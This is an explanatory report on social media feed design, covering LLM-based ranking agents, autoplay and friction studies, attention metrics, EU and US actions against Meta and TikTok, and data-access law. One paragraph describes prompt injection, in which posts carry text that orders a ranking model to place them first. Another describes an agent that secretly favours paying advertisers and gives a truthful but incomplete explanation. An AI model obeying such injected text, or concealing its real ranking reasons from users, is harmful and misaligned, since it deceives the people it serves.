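Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* that such systems could eventually eliminate the behavioural tracking that current feeds depend on. A conventional recommender learns what a post is about, and who will like it, largely from how great numbers of people react, so it needs to record what they do. Tracking also concentrates power, because the largest platforms collect the most data, which improves their ranking and attracts more users. The data also capture people's behaviour rather than what they would choose on reflection.

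A language model can read a post directly and compare it with a written statement of what someone wants. If it does this well enough, there is no need to record every pause and click. The quality of the ranking would depend mainly on the model's general training, so a newcomer wouldn't need a billion users to compete. Lazar and colleagues imagine a personal agent, a model that can use other software and search the web by itself. It could combine research papers from several sites and friends' posts from several networks in one feed. If the user objected to something, they could ask why it was there and correct the written statement.

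The argument depends on whether a language model's reading of posts can replace behavioural data. Those data show what a post is about, which a model can work out from the text, but they also help to show which of fifty similar posts is best. A model may struggle to tell from the words alone which joke is funny, and one Bonsai user had trouble even describing their own sense of humour. Other people's likes help somewhat with both problems.

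Lazar and colleagues cite research in which written profiles of people's tastes performed about as well as a standard method based on past behaviour. This makes it credible that such profiles could replace behavioural data, but the working systems haven't replaced it entirely. Alexandria reorders posts that X selected using behavioural data, Compass gives YouTube more of that data, and Bonsai offers popularity as a ranking factor. Several Bonsai users wanted their stated aims to guide the feed and the system to learn the rest from their behaviour. The evidence so far supports adding stated aims to behavioural data more than it supports replacing that data.

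A less ambitious version of the argument seems stronger. An agent could use public like counts without recording how long its user spends on each post. This would lose some precision but remove much of the tracking of individuals.

However, written aims create their own privacy problems. A sentence about someone's fears or hopes can reveal more than a month of clicks, and Lazar and colleagues accept that users would need tight control over such profiles. Some people won't want to write down their aims at all. One Bonsai user wanted to see less of a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to put that in writing.

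### Effort, mistakes and delay

Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that there is no easy solution to the effort an agent requires of its user, and call for careful design. A Bonsai user described the difficulty: "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control." People who want control with little effort need an agent that can work from very few instructions. Such an agent has to infer the rest of what they want, and the obvious evidence is their behavior. Reducing the effort therefore tends to bring tracking back, though an agent on the user's own device could at least keep the records there.

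*Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) had ten people try three versions of a Bluesky feed-builder, and several found a simpler version more demanding than one with more controls. Being able to see and correct the system's interpretation of their preferences mattered more than the number of controls. The paper also describes "preference debt", a burden that builds up as quick reactions become stored rules and someone eventually has to remove those that no longer fit.

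The agent's mistakes are harder to correct when it removes a good video than when it shows an unwanted one, because users can't complain about a video they never saw. In a test on 408 pairs of videos and preferences, Compass's matching method scored roughly 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If false matches and missed matches were equally common, about three in ten of its matches would be wrong, and it would miss about three in ten of the videos it should have matched.

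People who write posts can also cause mistakes on purpose through prompt injection, in which a post contains text that the model treats as an instruction, such as an order to rank the post first. Lazar and colleagues say no current system is immune. If a tool can only reorder posts, the result is a bad ranking, but an agent that can also send messages or make purchases could do far more harm.

Delay need not be a serious problem. The extension in the hostility experiment added about three seconds when the feed first loaded, and only 24 of 1,256 participants mentioned noticing. Later batches can load while the person is reading. Alexandria takes five to ten seconds, largely because it has to wait for X to supply enough posts. That is long enough to annoy people, since research on websites finds that attitudes worsen after about four seconds and that people often give up at around ten.

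The amount of computation grows with every post and every condition. People with access to Alexandria's full library of 78 values used about half of them, so a batch of 70 posts would need around 2,700 ratings. The Feed Elicitation system checks at least 10,000 posts to build a single feed. A platform can rate a post once and reuse the result for everybody, but ratings based on one person's own words are harder to reuse for others.

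Designers can reduce the cost by using the language model less. In Pilot, the model suggests rules for the user to approve, and ordinary software applies them to posts. El Malki and colleagues likewise expect that on a large platform, language models would help people set their goals while cheaper models would do most of the ranking. Lazar and colleagues rely on prices falling. In July 2025 they thought it plausible that consumer devices would run that year's most capable models within two years, which would also let people keep their aims private.

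### Phones, and whoever makes the agent

Falling prices won't make re-ranking possible in most phone apps. Kolluri and colleagues note that the large platforms' mobile apps generally don't allow this kind of modification, so Alexandria works only in a web browser. Compass is also limited to computers, though Barua and colleagues think it might be able to work on phones through accessibility features, which let other software read and operate the screen. A server-side feed such as Bonsai works on phones, but only on a network that opens its posts to outsiders. For now, neither approach can re-rank the feed in the Instagram or TikTok app.

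Getting people to keep an extension is also hard. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, 17,095 people installed one, and only 55% of them kept it for at least a week. Those participants hadn't chosen their ranker. People might keep a ranker longer if they had chosen it, but none of the studies of chosen rankers ran long enough to show this.

An agent's maker may also have aims that differ from the user's. In the table of three posts, the explainer ranks first with a score of 2.0. If a mortgage lender's article scores 1.6 and the maker secretly adds 0.5 for companies that pay it, the article moves into first place at 2.1. The user would have little reason to suspect anything, because the article is still useful. The maker would also be unusually well placed to sell higher rankings, because the user has told the agent what they are trying to do.

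Lazar and colleagues warn that if agents become the main route to everything online, they could give technology companies finer control over people's lives than platforms have now. Asking an agent to explain its choices offers limited protection, because a model's account of its reasoning doesn't always match how it reached its answer. In the mortgage example, the agent could truthfully answer "you asked for useful posts" without mentioning the payment.

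Written aims make it easier to catch such an agent, because the user can give the same text to a rival. If both agents read the same posts and instructions but only one keeps favouring a particular lender, the user has a reason to investigate. An unhappy user could also take the text to another agent and start again in a minute, which nobody can do with ten years of clicks stored on a company's servers. This works only if the maker lets people see and export everything the agent has recorded about them, including what it has inferred from their behaviour.

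## Autoplay, stopping points and the measurement of capture

Someone who chooses every rule a feed uses to rank posts can still scroll for an hour longer than they meant to. Changing the ranking formula doesn't remove features that hold attention whatever order the posts come in. These features affect how long a session lasts and how soon the next one starts.

### How a feed keeps going

With endless scrolling, the app requests more posts before the user gets to the last one, so the user never reaches the end. Older websites had a "next page" link at the bottom of the page, which people had to click to continue. Autoplay similarly starts the next video unless the viewer stops it. Notifications bring people back between sessions, at a time the company's software selects.

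Whether a feed has a stopping point also depends on its supply of posts. A chronological feed of followed accounts ends, in a sense, when the user reaches posts they saw last time, while a feed that can draw on strangers' posts practically never runs out.

A stopping point is any moment when continuing requires a decision. Suppose that after each clip a viewer has a 95% chance of watching another, so the average session is 20 clips long. If the app pauses after every tenth clip, and 30% of the people who would have continued decide to leave, the average falls to about 14. If only 5% leave, it falls to between 18 and 19. The effect of the pause depends almost entirely on how many people leave when it appears.

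People who set a time limit decide in advance how long to use an app, at a calmer moment. In the model of impulsive users, this is when people act on their considered preferences. With a short delay before an app opens, people still decide in the moment, but the reward is no longer instant.

### What experiments on friction found

In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, Schaffner and colleagues (2025) had some of 76 American Netflix users turn autoplay off. Those users watched significantly less per day and had shorter sessions. Participants were split on whether autoplay did them more harm than good, so it may capture some viewers and simply be convenient for others. Netflix episodes are also far longer than the clips in a feed, so autoplay acts many more times an hour in a feed.

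The evidence on delays comes mainly from the app one sec, which Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*. When someone tries to open an app such as Instagram, one sec makes them wait a few seconds and then asks whether they still want to open it. Over six weeks, 280 users backed out 36% of the time. They also tried to open the apps 37% less often in the last week than in the first. These figures compare people with their own earlier behaviour, and people who install such an app already want to cut down. In a follow-up experiment comparing the parts of the pause, the option to back out had the largest effect. The wait also helped, but a message urging people to think did not.

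The timing of notifications may matter more than their number. *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 237 people to different delivery schedules for two weeks. Those who got their notifications in three daily batches felt more attentive and more in control of their phones. Those who got none reported more anxiety and fear of missing out, so turning all notifications off isn't obviously the best setting.

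*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports the classic experiment on self-set limits, run in 2020. About 2,000 American Android users were given an app that tracked their phone use, and a random group could use it to set daily limits on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and similar apps. A new limit took effect the next day. Limits were optional, and someone with no self-control problem would have had no reason to set one. The group's use of these apps nevertheless fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and about 78% of its members were still using limits at the end.

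The researchers also paid another randomly chosen group to use the apps less for three weeks. The group's use was 56 minutes a day lower during the payments, 19 minutes lower in the three weeks afterward, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Some of the reduction lasted after the payments stopped, which suggests that people had been scrolling partly out of habit, but the effect was fading.

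Stricter measures can have larger effects and still fail because people drop them. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being* (2025), Castelo and colleagues asked 467 people to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. The block improved well-being and attention, but only about a quarter of participants kept it active on at least ten of the 14 days, even though all of them had volunteered.

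Weak measures can have little effect on use. By default, TikTok prompted teenagers after 60 minutes to enter a passcode if they wanted to continue. According to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024, average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, a drop of 1.4%, compared with 16% for the limits in *Digital Addiction*. The adults in that experiment chose their own limits, whereas TikTok chose the teenagers', so the difference probably reflects motivation as well as design.

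Interruptions don't have to annoy people. In a study by Barua and colleagues, Compass, the extension that asks YouTube Shorts viewers about their preferences as they watch, scored 84.1 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, compared with 83.2 for a version without the prompts. With 15 participants, the comparison could easily miss a real difference. Users could also make the prompts less frequent, an option that would help any pause feature meant to stay on for years.

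### Push and Pull

Many of these results are reductions in minutes of use or in attempts to open an app. Using an app less benefits people only if they would have regretted the time, so proving capture requires measuring what they would rather have done.

In *Push and Pull*, Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent (2024) propose a measure of attentional agency, which they define as the ability to direct one's attention according to one's own desires, goals and intentions. In their framework, the user wants to see things they value, while an "advocate", such as an advertiser or influencer, wants the user to see something in particular. The platform orders posts, giving weight $\lambda$ to the user's interests and $1-\lambda$ to the advocate's.

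The value of a feed to the user is the sum of the value of each post, discounted by its position because people pay less attention further down:

$$U=\sum_{n}\delta_n\,u_n$$

Here $u_n$ is the value to the user of the post in position $n$, and $\delta_n$ is the discount for that position. $V$ is the same sum for the advocate. The two measures are then

$$\text{Pull}=\frac{U_\lambda}{U_1}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{Push}=\frac{V_\lambda}{V_0}$$

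Pull is the value the user gets as a share of the most the platform could give them if it served only them. Push is the same share for the advocate. Both range from 0 to 1. Both can equal 1 if the user and the advocate want the same posts, but otherwise the platform usually has to trade one off against the other.

The three posts from earlier can illustrate the measurement. Each post's value to the user is the predicted chance that the user would call it worth their time, which was 0.20 for the quarrel, 0.60 for the friend's news and 0.80 for the explainer. In this example, the advocate is the person who posted the quarrel, who gets a value of 1 from that post and 0 from the others. A common discount, which Wojtowicz and colleagues mention, weights the first position at 1, the second at 0.63 and the third at 0.50.

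| Order of posts | Value to the user | Pull | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer, friend's news, quarrel | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Explainer, quarrel, friend's news | 1.23 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Quarrel, friend's news, explainer | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Ranking by engagement produced the order in the last row. It gives the viewer 77% of the value they could have had and gives the quarrel's author all of theirs. The viewer loses only 4% when the quarrel moves from third to second, but much more when it moves to the top.

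The framework's weakness is in the numbers it uses for the user's values. These are meant to be numbers that platforms already compute, which come mostly from behaviour. If we replace the survey predictions with the engagement scores of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.18, the engagement order becomes the best possible one and its Pull rises from 0.77 to 1.00, although the feed is the same. The paper acknowledges that its measures inherit the problems of inferring preferences from behaviour, and gives "attentional addiction" as a case where what people attend to differs from what is good for them.

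The second problem, which matters more for autoplay, is that the framework doesn't allow a post to have negative value, so an extra post can never make a feed worse. The fortieth clip at one in the morning counts as adding a little value or none, and an app that keeps its user watching indefinitely can still have a Pull of 1. One could fix this by subtracting something from each post's value for the time it takes. If 0.3 were subtracted per post, the quarrel would be worth −0.1 to the viewer in the example, and the best feed would stop after two posts. But deciding how much to subtract is the difficult part of measuring capture.

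Pull also compares a platform only with what it could do given its current knowledge of the user. A company that knows almost nothing about people's goals can get a perfect score by consistently following its poor guesses. The measure seems more useful for comparisons within one platform, such as whether teenagers get a lower Pull than adults from the same software.

### Regret and self-imposed limits

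In regret surveys, people judge the time they spent, so the surveys can detect sessions that went on too long. Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Reflect, not Regret*, logged which social app features 29 Android users opened over a week and asked them which uses they regretted. The reasons differed by feature. Feeds of followed accounts encouraged habitual checking, recommendations next to a search box led people away from what they had come to do, and short videos tempted them to watch a bit more. Designers can use such a survey to find where a stopping point would help, which they can't do with Push and Pull.

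Regret depends on what else the person could have been doing. Someone may regret an hour of clips watched before an exam but not an hour watched on a train, even though the app is the same. People may also report regret because they think they should feel it.

Willingness to set a limit is harder to fake, because the limit has consequences. In *Digital Addiction*, the 22 minutes a day that people cut with limits are a fairly direct measure of unwanted use. They are probably an underestimate, since some people don't realise they will overrun and so never set a limit. Using an economic model meant to account for this, the paper estimates that 31% of social media use is due to self-control problems, but this estimate depends on many more assumptions than the 22 minutes do.

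For the features in this section, self-set limits look like the best of the three measures, if someone checks whether people keep them. A person who deletes the limit after a week may have decided the time was worth it, or may have given in. Asking them the next morning would help distinguish the two.

### Europe's cases against TikTok and Meta

Regulators have acted without an agreed measure of capture. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that constantly rewarding users with new content through endless scrolling can push them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The maximum fine is 6% of the global turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. That would be about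 $11 billion if turnover in 2025 reached $186 billion, the most ByteDance reportedly hoped for.

A similar finding against Meta followed on 10 July, in an investigation opened in May 2024. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) names endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission thinks Meta should turn off autoplay and endless scrolling by default, add real screen-time breaks and make its recommender less engagement-oriented.

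On 6 November the Commission added a finding about "rabbit holes" on TikTok, where the feed responds to someone's past behaviour with one similar video after another, for instance about sadness or body image. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the finding relies on Articles 34 and 35 of the Act. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps against those risks.

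All of these findings are preliminary, and the companies can respond before the Commission decides on any fine. Verfassungsblog calls the legal basis of the Meta case contestable. TikTok may struggle to show that a prompt that saves 90 seconds a day is "effective", but the Commission would have little published evidence that removing endless scrolling does much better.

### What Meta agreed to in the United States

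American cases have focused on young people and on design, partly because of Section 230, a federal law that gives platforms some protection from liability for what users post. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that this law doesn't automatically shield a company from claims about how it designs its product. Endless scrolling and autoplay are good targets for such claims because the complaint doesn't depend on what the posts contain. According to Scientific American (2026), a Los Angeles jury had found Meta and Google negligent in March over such features on Instagram and YouTube and awarded $6 million, and both companies have appealed.

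Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories in August, after their trial had begun. A federal judge entered the judgment on 26 August, and it took effect the next day. Meta denies liability. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the payments at up to $17.1 billion, or roughly $18 billion including a separate settlement in Texas.

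PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) describes the terms in detail. The table compares the terms for users under 18 with what the Commission wants from Meta in Europe.

| Feature | The Commission's position | The American settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Endless scrolling | Off by default | No direct rule |
| Autoplay | Off by default | Teenagers can turn it off, and parents can require it |
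| Breaks | Real screen-time breaks | A notice after 15 minutes of continuous use; pauses at 60 and 90 minutes a day |
| Total time | – | Two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook, and none from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent agrees |
| Notifications | Part of the addictive design | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and muted during school hours |
| Recommendations | Less engagement-oriented | Option of a chronological feed of followed accounts |

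The daily limit is much stronger than TikTok's prompt because only a parent can lift it. But messaging and videos of 22 minutes or longer don't count towards it, and a teenager who runs out of time can go to another company's app. If teenagers on Meta's apps resembled those on TikTok, who averaged 107 minutes a day, the average teenager would stay 13 minutes under the limit. New Mexico, which sued separately, obtained a ceiling of 90 hours a month, which averages three hours a day but lets a teenager spend ten hours on the apps in one day.

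The autoplay rule is weaker than the rule for the chronological feed. Meta must keep the option to turn autoplay off within three taps or swipes, but its experience with hiding like counts suggests that few people will change a default setting. Meta has to offer the chronological feed to new teenage users within ten days and again every 90 days, without preselecting either answer, unless they turn the reminders off.

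The terms would become stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accepted equivalent ones. The night block would then run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says the daily limit would drop to one hour. But according to PPC Land, the agreement sets a limit of one hour per app and keeps the two-hour total. Under those terms, a teenager who uses only Instagram would have their daily limit halved, while one who splits their time evenly between Instagram and Facebook could still use the full two hours. About 30% of the settlement money also depends on Meta's rivals accepting similar limits and payments, and Meta (2026) has called on TikTok and YouTube to join.

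None of this has produced results yet. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the chronological option, and until late February 2027 to introduce the daily limit and the night block. The time rules then last five years, or longer if the rivals join. An independent auditor will receive data on how the pauses perform among teenagers who average at least 60 minutes a day and among those who average at least 90. Those data could show how many teenagers leave at a pause and how many are back ten minutes later, but Meta or the auditor would have to ask the ones who left whether they were glad they did.

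## Advertising income, data access and running costs

Pauses, calmer rankings and unranked feeds can all reduce the time people spend on an app. Most large platforms earn their money by showing ads during that time, so a company that adopts one of these designs may lose income. An outsider who builds an alternative doesn't face that risk but needs data that the platform holds and can refuse to share.

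### From minutes to income

A feed's advertising income is roughly the number of ads shown multiplied by their average price, and people who scroll for longer see more ads. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) attributes $63.06 billion of that, or nearly 98%, to advertising. Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier, and the average price rose 14%. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), published by DoNews, reports that daily users of Meta's apps grew by only 3%, to 3.64 billion. The average user therefore saw about 7% more ads, either because they stayed longer or because Meta fitted more ads into each visit.

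If people spent 1% less time on Meta's apps and saw 1% fewer ads, while ad prices and Meta's costs stayed the same, Meta would lose $631 million in revenue a quarter. Its operating income, which is revenue minus running costs, would fall by the same amount. Operating income was $22.9 billion in the quarter, excluding the charge for the settlement over teenagers' safety, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*.

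| Fall in time spent | Advertising income lost per quarter | Share of operating income |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.6 billion | 3% |
| 7%, as with the prosocial rankers on Facebook | $4.4 billion | 19% |
| 20%, as with the chronological feed on Facebook | $12.6 billion | 55% |

The losses in the last two rows are too high because they are based on applying results from Facebook to all of Meta's apps. The true loss could be smaller in every row, since advertisers might pay more for scarcer places and Meta could put more ads into the time that remained. Meta's income is growing at 26% a year, so after a one-time drop of 1% it would return to its previous level in about 16 days. Even years later, though, it would still be 1%, or about $2.5 billion a year, below what Meta would have earned without the new design, and that is the comparison a manager will make.

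Avoiding legal penalties can offset some of this loss. The charge for the teenagers' settlement was $9.89 billion, equal to about four years of that loss. If a company expects further penalties of that size for designs that keep people on a platform too long, giving up 1% of time spent may cost less.

Competition makes platforms less willing to accept a loss of advertising income. Meta argued in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". This argument serves Meta's interests, since it wants its rivals to accept the same limits, but the incentive it describes is real. If half the time that people save on Instagram goes to TikTok, Meta still bears the full cost of the change while users get only half the benefit.

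Maximising advertising income isn't quite the same as maximising time spent on the platform. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, model a platform that can either sell people's attention to advertisers or direct it to creators, who work harder when they have a larger audience. For example, a skilled woodworker might make careful videos only if 1,000 people see them, on a platform where 600 people like woodworking. The platform may show the videos to 400 others who get nothing from them. The 600 then get better videos and stay longer, and the platform sells ads in the extra time.

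In the model, a feed that earns the most from advertising therefore shows some people posts that aren't worth their attention, even though the platform knows which subjects they like. Chen and colleagues also find that a platform which earns less per ad relies more on rewarding creators with audiences, because this becomes cheaper than paying them. Restricting targeted advertising could then make recommendations worse. The model assumes a single platform and viewers who can't judge a post before watching it, so it shows that advertising could have this effect, but not how large the effect is.

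### Staff targets and launch decisions

Engineers and product managers decide whether to change a feed by looking at test results and their team's target, rather than a quarterly income statement. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of researchers and former platform staff, explains that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a follow-up based partly on conversations with designers and product managers, adds that promotions and bonuses often depend on such gains.

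Suppose a manager has a target of raising daily minutes on an app by 1% in six months. In a two-week test, cutting annoying notifications would lower minutes by 0.3%, while adding autoplay to a new part of the app would raise them by 0.4%. Cutting notifications might raise minutes after a year, because fewer people would give up on the app. But the manager will probably choose autoplay, even if the chief executive sincerely wants people to be glad they use the app, because the bonus would arrive before the benefit of fewer notifications.

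A long holdout would reveal that benefit. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that a platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but that most platforms run no holdout longer than a quarter. Short tests also tend to overstate the effects of the changes they are used to select. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes, none of which affects time spent. Chance typically moves each result up or down by about 0.1%, and the company launches every change that appears to add at least 0.2%. About 23 changes will pass by luck, with an average apparent gain of 0.24%. The company's teams can report gains that add up to more than 5%, while a holdout would show no gain. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. A company can reduce it by using one part of the data to choose which changes to launch and the rest to measure their effects.

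Small platforms need to put a larger share of their users in a holdout to detect the same effect. If about half of users are still active after a year, detecting a difference of one percentage point in that share requires a holdout of roughly 20,000 people, by the usual statistical standards. That is 2% of a service with a million users. Detecting a tenth of a point requires about two million people, which is twice as many as the service has but less than 0.1% of the people who use Meta's apps each day. People in a holdout also go without the company's improvements and can't take part in tests of newer features that build on them.

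Moehring and colleagues want the law to require holdouts of at least 12 months, with published results and an independent audit. They would also make platforms publish the measures they use to judge the teams that design feeds. Publishing these measures would cost almost nothing and would show whether a company that talks about well-being pays its staff for increasing the time people spend on its app. The holdout rule suits large companies better than small ones, and several large companies have already run long holdouts. A year-long holdout would need to include a regret or satisfaction survey as well as retention, because people can keep returning to an app they wish they used less.

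### Charging for something else

A company that doesn't depend on advertising has less reason to maximize the time users spend on its platform. The Knight-Georgetown Institute finds that the most promising new feed designs are on platforms with income besides advertising. LinkedIn and the dating app Hinge sell advertising but also charge some users, who pay for a result such as a job or a partner. Hinge asks users whether they went on a date and how it went, which measures the result much more directly than time in the app would. WeAre8, a video and text platform, shares its advertising income with users and charities. Graze lets people who run Bluesky feeds sell sponsored posts in them, and readers who see too many can stop using the feed without leaving Bluesky.

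These examples were chosen to show that alternatives exist, and they don't establish that the source of income causes the better design. Dating and job-hunting have a natural end point that a general social feed lacks. Subscriptions also don't remove the incentive to encourage longer use. Netflix charges a monthly fee and still plays the next episode automatically, perhaps because people who watch more are less likely to cancel.

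Subscriptions would also have to be expensive to replace advertising income. Meta's advertising income is about $5.80 a month for each daily user, so if only one in twenty subscribed, each subscriber would have to pay roughly $115 a month. Meta's other income from its apps, mainly from business messages on WhatsApp and paid verification, was $690 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge*. The 2026 figures imply about $1.1 billion, which is fast growth but still under 2% of revenue.

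Meta may earn more from AI agents in future. EconoTimes reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's Muse agent in six weeks, and that Meta has said it may earn income from fees on purchases. Such fees would make Meta's income depend less on how much time people spend on its platforms. They would also give Meta a reason to steer people towards buying things, a similar incentive to that of the agent maker in the earlier example, who took money from a mortgage lender.

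### Other people's posts and likes

An outside service that ranks someone's Facebook feed needs their friends' posts and, to match Facebook's predictions, a record of who reacted to which posts. Users can share their own posts and likes, but these are of little use for ranking. A friend who told 100 people about an illness hasn't agreed to let a ranking company see the post, and the people who commented on it haven't agreed to share their comments either.

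Supporters of middleware reasonably reply that the person who chose the service can already read those posts, and that asking software to sort them is much like asking an assistant to sort the mail. Facebook also holds all the same data and uses it to sell advertisements. But a popular ranking service could combine data from its many customers into a detailed record of people who had never heard of it.

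An outside app on Facebook collected data about its users and their friends, and the data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties related to the scandal, according to Gerut, and Meta plans to appeal. Penalties of that size give a company a real reason to refuse outsiders access to its data, though the reason is also convenient.

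Several fixes are possible, and each one takes something away from the ranker.

| Fix | What it protects | What the ranker gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Share public posts only | Anything people share only with friends | Most personal news |
| Ask everyone whose data is involved | People who refuse or don't answer | Their posts and reactions |
| Share totals without names | Who liked what | Matching people who have similar tastes |
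| Run the ranker on the platform's servers and let no data out | Everything the ranker reads | Independence from the platform |

Bluesky largely avoids the dispute because its posts and likes are public, and users knew this, or could have known it, when they joined. Facebook can't now make public the posts that people have already shared in confidence.

Asking for consent is the fairest approach in principle, but few people change optional settings. If one person in ten agreed, a ranker would receive only about a tenth of the likes, and the missing ones would include likes from many of the friends whose posts the user most wanted. Sharing only totals works well for a post with 5,000 likes, but if only three people can see a post and it has three likes, the total reveals who liked it.

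Running an outside ranker's software inside the platform protects privacy best and would let the ranker use data on people's reactions without removing that data from the platform. But it would require the platform's cooperation, and the platform would control how much computing power the ranker could use. Ranking with a language model would reduce the need for reaction data, but the ranker would still need access to the posts.

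### Who decides what an extension may do

A ranker can work without the platform's cooperation by running in the user's browser, if the browser allows it. In 2019 Google announced new rules for extensions to its Chrome browser, known as Manifest V3. Extensions had been able to examine each request that a page made and decide on the spot whether to block it. Manifest V3 instead has them give Chrome a limited number of blocking rules in advance, which Chrome then applies. Gamba and colleagues report that this substantially reduced what ad blockers could do. Google, the largest seller of the ads that people were blocking, said the change would make browsing safer and faster.

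Re-ranking is still possible in Chrome under the new rules. The extension that Piccardi and colleagues built replaces a function inside the web page, so it doesn't need the capability that Google removed. The case matters more as a precedent, because it shows that a browser maker can weaken a whole class of tools without banning any of them. People who care enough can switch to Firefox, which kept the old interface, or Brave, which applies the ad blockers' lists itself.

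Gamba and colleagues use the term depoliticization for turning a question that people could argue about, such as what users may block, into a technical specification that looks like a settled fact. They see this here and in spam filters, recommender systems and automated financial advice. It can happen while the product improves. In the early days of spam filtering, volunteers kept lists of offending senders and argued in public about who belonged on them. Large email providers later replaced the lists with software trained on data that only they held. People now get much less spam, but a small organisation whose messages disappear has no good way to find out why or to object.

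The paper gives three conditions for people to keep contesting such choices: information they can gather without the company's help, infrastructure the company doesn't control, and a formal way to challenge decisions. Ad blocking once met all three. Volunteers could see which addresses served ads, extensions let them block those addresses, and anyone who disliked the main list could copy and modify it. The large recommender systems never met any of these conditions. An extension that re-sorts a feed can't see which posts the platform considered and rejected, so its users can't show what the ranking left out.

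Gamba and colleagues note that in the consolidated American lawsuits over harm to minors, the court let claims about parental controls and session limits go ahead but dismissed every claim that would have required platforms to change how they rank posts.

Four histories chosen by the researchers can't prove a general rule, and the paper acknowledges that its evidence doesn't show whether better spam filters required the loss of public argument. Perhaps they did, since spammers read public lists too. The three conditions are still a useful test for new systems. Bluesky does fairly well on the first two, because its posts are public and anyone can host a feed, but users have no formal way to challenge the company's choice of default feeds.

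The same test applies to the personal agents that could one day assemble a feed from several networks. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024 and later gave to a foundation. Anyone can propose changes to the standard and read the discussions. But the foundation's board, which controls its budget and membership, consists of companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gamba and colleagues point out that groups representing users have no formal standing. For now, people can run their own software under the standard without a provider's permission, so the outcome is more open than it was for Chrome's extensions.

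### Unfollow Everything

Platforms can also take action against the people who make the tools. Louis Barclay, a British developer, released Unfollow Everything, an extension that emptied a Facebook user's feed by automatically unfollowing their friends, groups and pages. Facebook already let people do this by hand, one at a time. Fortune (2024) reported that in 2021 the company sent Barclay a letter demanding that he stop and banned him from Facebook for life, and that he withdrew the tool because he feared a lawsuit.

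Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to release a new version. In May 2024, before he had built it, lawyers from the Knight Institute at Columbia University sued Meta on his behalf. They asked the court to rule that Section 230 protects tools that give people control over what they see online. The law is better known for shielding platforms, but one part covers software that helps users filter content.

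The court never decided that question. On 22 November 2024, the judge dismissed the case because Zuckerman hadn't built the tool yet, according to the digital rights group EFF. The dismissal allows him to sue again. His lawyer said in the Knight Institute's *Federal Judge Says Challenge in Zuckerman v. Meta Cannot Go Forward Yet* that she looked forward to the court considering the argument later. The institute now lists the case as concluded.

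The ruling was narrow and concerned only timing, and courts often decline to judge a product that doesn't exist. But it means developers have to build the product, and perhaps risk Barclay's punishment, before they can learn whether the law protects them. A professor with free legal help might accept that, but a hobbyist who depends on Facebook to stay in touch with family probably won't.

### Utah requires an opening

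Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires social media companies to let people in Utah share their data with other services through a connection built on an open technical standard. The data include their posts, social connections and reactions to other people's posts. With the user's permission, third parties can also retrieve the user's posts and be notified of new ones. The connection must work continuously, so a one-time download when a user leaves is not enough.

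Harvard's Ash Center says the law targets "walled gardens" that make leaving a platform extremely difficult. The state's House passed the law by 64 votes to 1. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, told Deseret News (2025) that several other states, both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning, were interested in copying it.

The Act helps people who want to change networks much more than people who want a different ranker on the same network, because it gives access to what a user has written and a ranker needs the posts the user is going to read. If a woman in Salt Lake City wants an outside service to sort her Facebook feed, each of her friends would have to authorise it to fetch their posts, and the Act gives no such right to a friend in Nevada. The Act also lets companies withhold their ranking systems and anything they have inferred about a user.

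Utah's current law counts other people's replies to a user's posts as part of that user's data. The Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) removes those replies from July 2027, and requires a person's consent before a company shares their data as part of somebody else's transfer. This answers the main privacy complaint, but outside rankers will lose reaction data that might have helped them. The amendments also no longer require a platform to offer other companies an equivalent of its own internal connections, and they make clear that no company has to accept incoming data.

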